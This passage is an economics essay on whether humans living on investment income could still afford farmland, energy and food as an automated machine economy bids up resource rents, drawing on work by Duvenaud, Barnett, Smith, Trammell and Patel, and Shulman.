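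Solar power's high output per acre also makes it easier to outbid farmers for land. At 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, an acre of panels brings in $12,000 a year, while an acre of corn at this season's forecast price brings in about $830. Panels cost far more than seed, but the extra revenue leaves plenty of money for rent. Data centers and factories may earn even more per acre, and they often need flat land near water, roads and power lines, which also suits farming. Solar power's efficiency therefore reduces the amount of farmland that machines would bid for, but does little to protect the farmers who work that land.

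The mandate was a political choice, and Congress limited how much corn ethanol could count towards it. Commercial demand from machines would have no such limit unless a legislature set one. But a company stops buying land when it becomes too expensive, while a legal quota applies at any price. Suppose a normal harvest is 100 bushels, distilleries must take 36, and a drought destroys 14. Everyone else then has 50 bushels instead of 64, a drop of 22%.

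Something like this happened in 2012, when heat and drought badly damaged the US corn crop. The head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization called for a temporary suspension of the mandate, but the EPA refused. Fuel companies could meet part of their quota, though, with credits for ethanol they had blended earlier.

The government could also have reversed the mandate, and corn bound for distilleries could have gone to mills and feedlots within weeks. Land covered by solar panels and data centers has no crop to redirect. If a harvest failed in a digital economy, somebody would have to clear that land and grow a new crop, and humans would need enough stored grain to last until then.

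## Humans living on investments when machines run short of land and energy

The ethanol mandate capped how much corn fuel could count towards it, and farmers had years to plant more corn, but a growing machine economy could go on bidding for farmland for decades. The computer scientist David Duvenaud has compared humans in such an economy to monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue on their behalf, and some own index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies. But the representatives produce less wealth than other humans and gradually lose influence. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent.

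In his interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud predicts that most goods and services will first become much cheaper, and that humans may live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. He expects the frightening phase to begin only after the economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource, perhaps land or power, becomes scarce again.

Kulveit and colleagues call the comfortable period *relative disempowerment*, in which humans keep a lot of wealth but lose their influence over the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, humans struggle to meet basic needs. The change might come unevenly. Food and other goods that use a lot of land or energy could become too expensive for people to afford, while entertainment, new drugs and intellectual work such as medical advice stay cheap.

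### Wages, rents and technology

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how fixed resources can hold down wages. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace humans in every job.) His model of output is

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

where A is the level of technology, L is human and AI labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. Investment can increase L and K but not W. In a competitive market, the exponents are also the shares of income that go to labor, capital and land.

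Suppose c is 0.05, and L and K both double on the same land. Output rises by a factor of 2^0.95, or 1.93, so output per worker falls by 3.4%, and wages fall with it. Better technology could easily make up for the lower wages. But the rent on each acre rises by 93%, so a day's wage rents half as much land as before. Technology can't reverse this in Barnett's model, because a higher A raises wages and rents in the same proportion. To offset it, technology would have to reduce the amount of land a worker needs.

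Barnett thinks innovation could keep wages high for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Dividends, welfare payments or charity could still support people whose wages fell that low, so he isn't predicting starvation.

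The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful about work. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he imagines an AI that could produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment, or $2,000 by using the same computing power for engineering. The AI is better used for engineering, leaving the appointment to a human doctor, even one who produces only $200 of value. This argument depends on a shortage of something that AI needs and humans don't, such as computer chips. But humans also need energy, and Smith warns that the owners of AI could bid up its price until humans couldn't afford food. He therefore wants laws that keep data centers from taking too much land and energy.

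A shortage of chips would also help humans who live on investments, because a company that can't get chips has no reason to rent a field for a data center. In most economists' models, humans eventually depend on investments for their income. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), labor's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model of growth if automation goes far enough.

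### How much humans could afford to rent

Let Y be all income in a year. The owners of land, energy sources and other natural resources receive θY of it, where θ is the resource income share. Keeping humans alive takes up a fraction φ of these resources, measured by value, so at market rents humans pay φθY. Their total income is sY. They can afford the resources they need only if

s ≥ φθ

(Humans also have to pay for everything else that goes into food and shelter, such as machinery. In the reference economy this comes to $800 each, or 0.0064% of all income, so the condition leaves it out.)

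Humans in the reference economy receive 0.1% of all income. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on inequality after full automation, puts the share of income earned by natural resources, θ, at about 5% today. If θ stays at 5%, humans can afford up to 0.1% / 5% = 2% of the world's resources. If it rises to 20%, they can afford up to 0.5%, and if it rises to 100%, up to 0.1%.

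The condition doesn't depend on the size of the economy. If output doubles while s, φ and θ stay the same, human income doubles and so do the rents that humans pay. So even if everyone's dividends become 800 times as large, people won't necessarily be able to afford more land.

Machines could price humans out of food even if resources never took a larger share of income than they do now. That share, 5% of world output, was about $5.9 trillion in 2025 and would be $5,000 trillion in the reference economy. If that money pays for the same resources, the average rent is about 850 times as high as today. The land and energy that cost each human $200 a year would then cost about $170,000, while the average human has $12,500. The opening section made human survival look very cheap because it assumed that resource rents stay at today's level.

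This calculation also suggests how long the comfortable period might last. At $200 each, humans use about 27% of today's resources by value. If they kept using that much and θ stayed at 5%, they would need about 1.4% of all income. Their share starts near 100%, so if it shrank by 2% a year, it would take more than 200 years to reach 1.4%. If it shrank by a quarter every month, as in the example based on Hanson's economy, it would take fifteen months.

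### How much land eight billion humans need

Farms and pastures cover about 12 billion acres, or 37% of the world's land outside Antarctica. About two thirds of this is pasture, so humans could live on much less land if they gave up most meat.

At recent US yields, an acre grows enough corn to provide 2,000 calories a day for 23 people, or enough soybeans for nearly nine. If everyone got half their calories from each, eight billion people would need about 630 million acres, or 2% of the world's land. That assumes farmers everywhere match US yields and nobody wastes any food.

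Food made without farming could take even less land. Some companies already use electricity to split water and feed the hydrogen to edible bacteria. The food a human eats in a year contains about 850 kilowatt-hours of energy. Suppose a tenth of the electricity ends up as energy in food. An acre of solar panels that generates 400,000 kilowatt-hours a year could then feed 47 people, and feeding everyone would take 170 million acres, or 0.5% of Earth's land.

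The table treats each share of the land as if it were φ.

| Source of food | Land needed | Share of land | Income share humans need if θ is 5% | If θ is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming as it is today | 12 billion acres | 37% | 1.9% | 37% |
| Corn and soybeans at US yields | 630 million acres | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Bacteria grown with solar power | 170 million acres | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.5% |

With 0.1% of all income, humans couldn't afford anything like today's farming, even with θ at 5%. A diet of corn and soybeans would take all their money, and a diet of bacteria would take less than half. If θ reached 100%, they couldn't afford any of the three and would need food that used only a fifth as much land as the bacteria.

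Homes would take up another 0.6% of the land if each human had 100 square meters of ground (about 1,100 square feet), though tall buildings could greatly reduce this.

Area is only a rough guide to φ, because some acres are worth far more than others. According to Trammell and Patel, pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, while good cropland in Iowa sells for more than $10,000. If corn and soybeans grew on land worth five times the average, that land would make up 10% of all land by value, and humans would need 0.5% of all income at today's θ.

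Some farmland could also become cheaper relative to other land, since solar companies might pay the most for sunny deserts and very little for cool, cloudy places where potatoes grow well. Resources also include minerals and fuels, which humans need little of to stay alive. If land earned half of all resource income, and growing human food used 2% of the land by value and almost none of the other resources, φ would be about 1%.

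A group can meet the condition and still include people who starve. Someone with a tenth of the average human income, or $1,250 a year, could not afford even the bacteria, because at today's θ they could afford an average person's needs only if φ were 0.2% or less.

### Whether resources will take a larger share of income

Trammell and Patel take their 5% figure from Eden and Kuruc's *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024), which adds up the income from farmland, timber, minerals and fossil fuels. That income was less than 5% of world income, about 3% in the main calculation, and its share showed no trend from 1970 to 2020 even though the population doubled. Eden and Kuruc leave out urban land because its value comes mostly from buildings and nearby people, and because humans can build more cities. Trammell and Patel note that land under business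 parks could similarly become more valuable in an automated economy.

Whether θ rises depends on how easily producers can use machines and labor to replace natural resources. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If resources become 1% more expensive relative to machines and labor, producers use σ% less of them relative to those other inputs. At a σ of 1, the higher price and the lower use cancel out, so resources keep the same share of income. In the model that Eden and Kuruc use,

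θ / (1 − θ) changes in proportion to (G/E)^(1/σ − 1)

where G is the combined amount of labor and capital, and E is the amount of natural resources in use. The table starts from a θ of 5% and increases G 800-fold while E stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | New θ | Largest φ that humans with 0.1% of income can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.4% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% |
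| 0.8 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.1% |

Since 1970, labor and capital have grown much faster than the use of natural resources, while resources' share of income has stayed flat. Eden and Kuruc therefore estimate a σ of 1. But they have little confidence in what would happen with a much larger population, and their data come from an economy that grew several-fold, not 800-fold. A σ of 0.8 would be hard to distinguish from 1 in fifty years of noisy data, but it would reduce what humans can afford by about three quarters.

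Trammell and Patel think θ may stay low for a long time. They expect it to approach 100% only as the world nears technological maturity, when there is little left to invent and solar panels and robot factories fill the planet. Companies can keep building more robots, so competition pushes a robot's price down towards the cost of the land, energy and materials that went into it. The Earth's supply of these is limited, so their owners end up with the income.

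The essay doesn't date this change or model how it would happen, so the 100% is a limiting case rather than a forecast. Investors would probably still want some return for waiting, and if digital minds earned wages, as they do in the reference economy, those wages would also take part of the income. Eden and Kuruc cite an estimate that land in farming societies earned somewhat more than 20% of income. If land merely regained that share, humans in the reference economy could still afford only about 0.5% of the world's resources.

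Smith gives a reason why θ might stay low. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If chips remain much harder to produce than electricity, machines will spend their money on chips, and chip makers will earn more of the income than landowners.

Replies to Trammell and Patel have concentrated on s rather than θ. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that machines will replace labor easily, but objects that the argument leaves out the supply and demand for capital. If returns fall as machines multiply, people who live on dividends will have less to pay the rent with. One of Duvenaud's co-authors, citing Millidge, commented under the essay that AIs would end up owning nearly all capital, rather than the descendants of today's rich, because AIs would understand new kinds of capital better than human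 investors do. If s falls to almost nothing, humans can't pay even at today's θ.

Trammell was more optimistic when he talked with Patel in June 2026, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He argued that if capital became productive enough to automate a lot of work, a small amount of savings would buy much more a year later, because interest rates would be high and nearly everything would become cheaper except services that people specifically want from a human. He was describing the early years of automation. Food would be another exception if machines bid up the rent on farmland faster than technology reduced the land needed to grow food.

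The same conversation gives a reason to expect competition for land won't stop by itself. Trammell pointed out that some rich people never seem to have enough capital, so they save more and end up with most of the wealth. Patel added that evolution among AIs and companies would probably favor those that want to grow. Such owners would keep bidding for land after a typical human consumer had lost interest.

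### Keeping the land

The monkeys in Duvenaud's analogy lived in a forest before they had to rent one. But a human who owns enough land to live on doesn't have to worry about rising rents, because they raise the owner's income as much as the cost of staying there.

Suppose humans own a fraction h of the world's natural resources by value, and receive a fraction k of all other income. Their total share of income is then s = hθ + k(1 − θ), and the condition becomes

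hθ + k(1 − θ) ≥ φθ

If h is at least φ, this holds for every θ. If h is smaller, humans have to pay for the missing resources out of their other income, which becomes a smaller part of the total as θ rises. The table assumes that φ is 2% and k is 0.1%.

| Share of resources humans own | Highest θ at which they can afford to live |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 100% |

Selling land need not ruin its human owners if they get a high enough price. Suppose a plot rents for $1,000 a year and investments earn 5%. If buyers expect the rent to grow by 4% a year forever, they will pay $1,000 / (0.05 − 0.04) = $100,000 for it, and a seller who invests that money can rent the plot back forever. If buyers expect growth of only 2%, they will pay about $33,000, and if the rent then grows by 4% anyway, the seller will run out of money after about forty years. Human sellers would risk accepting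 too little if AI buyers were better at predicting rents, as they probably would be.

At $10,000 an acre, the 0.08 acres that could supply one person with corn and soybeans currently cost about $800. But many people don't have that much to invest. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% had no stocks in 2022. The price would also rise if eight billion people all tried to buy a plot.

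Owning a home doesn't help much. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, but most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people. The price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture, yet its owner has far too little land to grow food. The house may also lose value if the buyers with the most money want other things.

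Duvenaud uses the decline of England's landowning aristocrats as a warning. Their decline is evidence against relying on land to stay rich, but it is weaker evidence that landowners would struggle to afford food, because the cheap grain that lowered their rents also made bread cheaper. If machines instead bid up the price of land, human landowners would gain just when other humans needed help.

Human landowners would still depend on the majority to respect their claim, and land taxes could force them to sell. Duvenaud imagines a family on an acre of land who have opted out of the machine economy and want only to be left alone. Others in society come to see them as "criminally decadent", because the same acre and sunlight could support perhaps millions of virtual beings whom everyone finds more sympathetic and deserving. The majority may then believe that taking the acre is the moral thing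 to do.

The majority would also gain more from squeezing humans as θ rose. Reserving 2% of the world's resources for humans costs everyone else roughly 0.02 × θ of all income. At a θ of 5%, this is $100 trillion a year in the reference economy, or $10 for each digital mind. At 100%, it is $2,000 trillion, or $200 each. The incentive to repeal the laws that Smith wants would grow too. A limit on data centers is easiest to pass while land is still cheap, but repealing it becomes more valuable as rents rise.

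### Waste heat and space

Waste heat might also limit the machine economy before it covered the Earth. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Carl Shulman has argued that this would be the hardest limit for technology to overcome. Humans use on the order of 10^13 watts today, while about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Shulman suggests that the most energy civilization could sustainably use on Earth might be close to 5% or 10% of that sunlight.

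Solar panels on the ground add fairly little heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Fusion reactors and power beamed down from orbit would add more. If they supplied 10^16 watts, they would add about 20 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, roughly five times the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

This limit protects humans only if somebody enforces it. Computer chips can work at temperatures that would kill wheat, so machines could make the planet uninhabitable for humans long before it became too hot for the chips. A digital parliament might limit total heat and sell permits to release it, which would make the permits another scarce resource. If humans could afford 0.1% of a 10^16-watt limit, each of 8 billion people would have 1,250 watts, or about half of what the average person uses today.

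Shulman expects the heat problem to push industry into space, where solar energy and minerals are more plentiful and computers can send their results back to Earth. The option to move could help humans by limiting land rents even before much industry had moved. By Ricardo's theory of rent, a company won't pay more for land than it saves by not going somewhere else. If electricity costs one cent more per kilowatt-hour in orbit than on Earth, an acre that generates 400,000 kilowatt-hours a year is worth at most $4,000 a year to a company that could use either.

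At that rent, the land for a year's corn and soybeans would cost about $315, which even a human with $1,250 a year could pay on top of the $800 for other costs. The land used by today's farming, about 1.5 acres per human, would cost $6,000, which the average human in the reference economy could afford but a poor one could not. Rents would stay at this level however large the economy grew, as long as there was unused room in space. But minds that need to react quickly to events on Earth couldn't move there so easily and might pay much more.

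Space would eventually fill up too. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity to shed heat. If machines' energy use doubled every year, they would go from using all of the Earth's share to using all of the rest in 31 years.

By then, though, the Earth would be a tiny part of the economy's resources. If sunlight cost the same everywhere, humans could rent the Earth's entire supply for less than half a billionth of all income. If they received 0.1% of all income, they could easily afford it. The most dangerous time for humans would be earlier, when machines had filled the Earth's best land but couldn't yet leave cheaply.

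Humans would also need to keep their share of income from shrinking too far as the economy spread into space. If their income stopped growing at the level in the reference economy, their 0.1% share would fall to half a billionth after the economy doubled 21 more times. To avoid that, they would have to own part of the companies that built the new power plants and factories. Trammell and Patel worry that small investors can't buy into many fast-growing companies while they are still private. Private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. But Trammell said in the 2026 conversation that he expects buying a stake in the whole economy to become easier in the long run.
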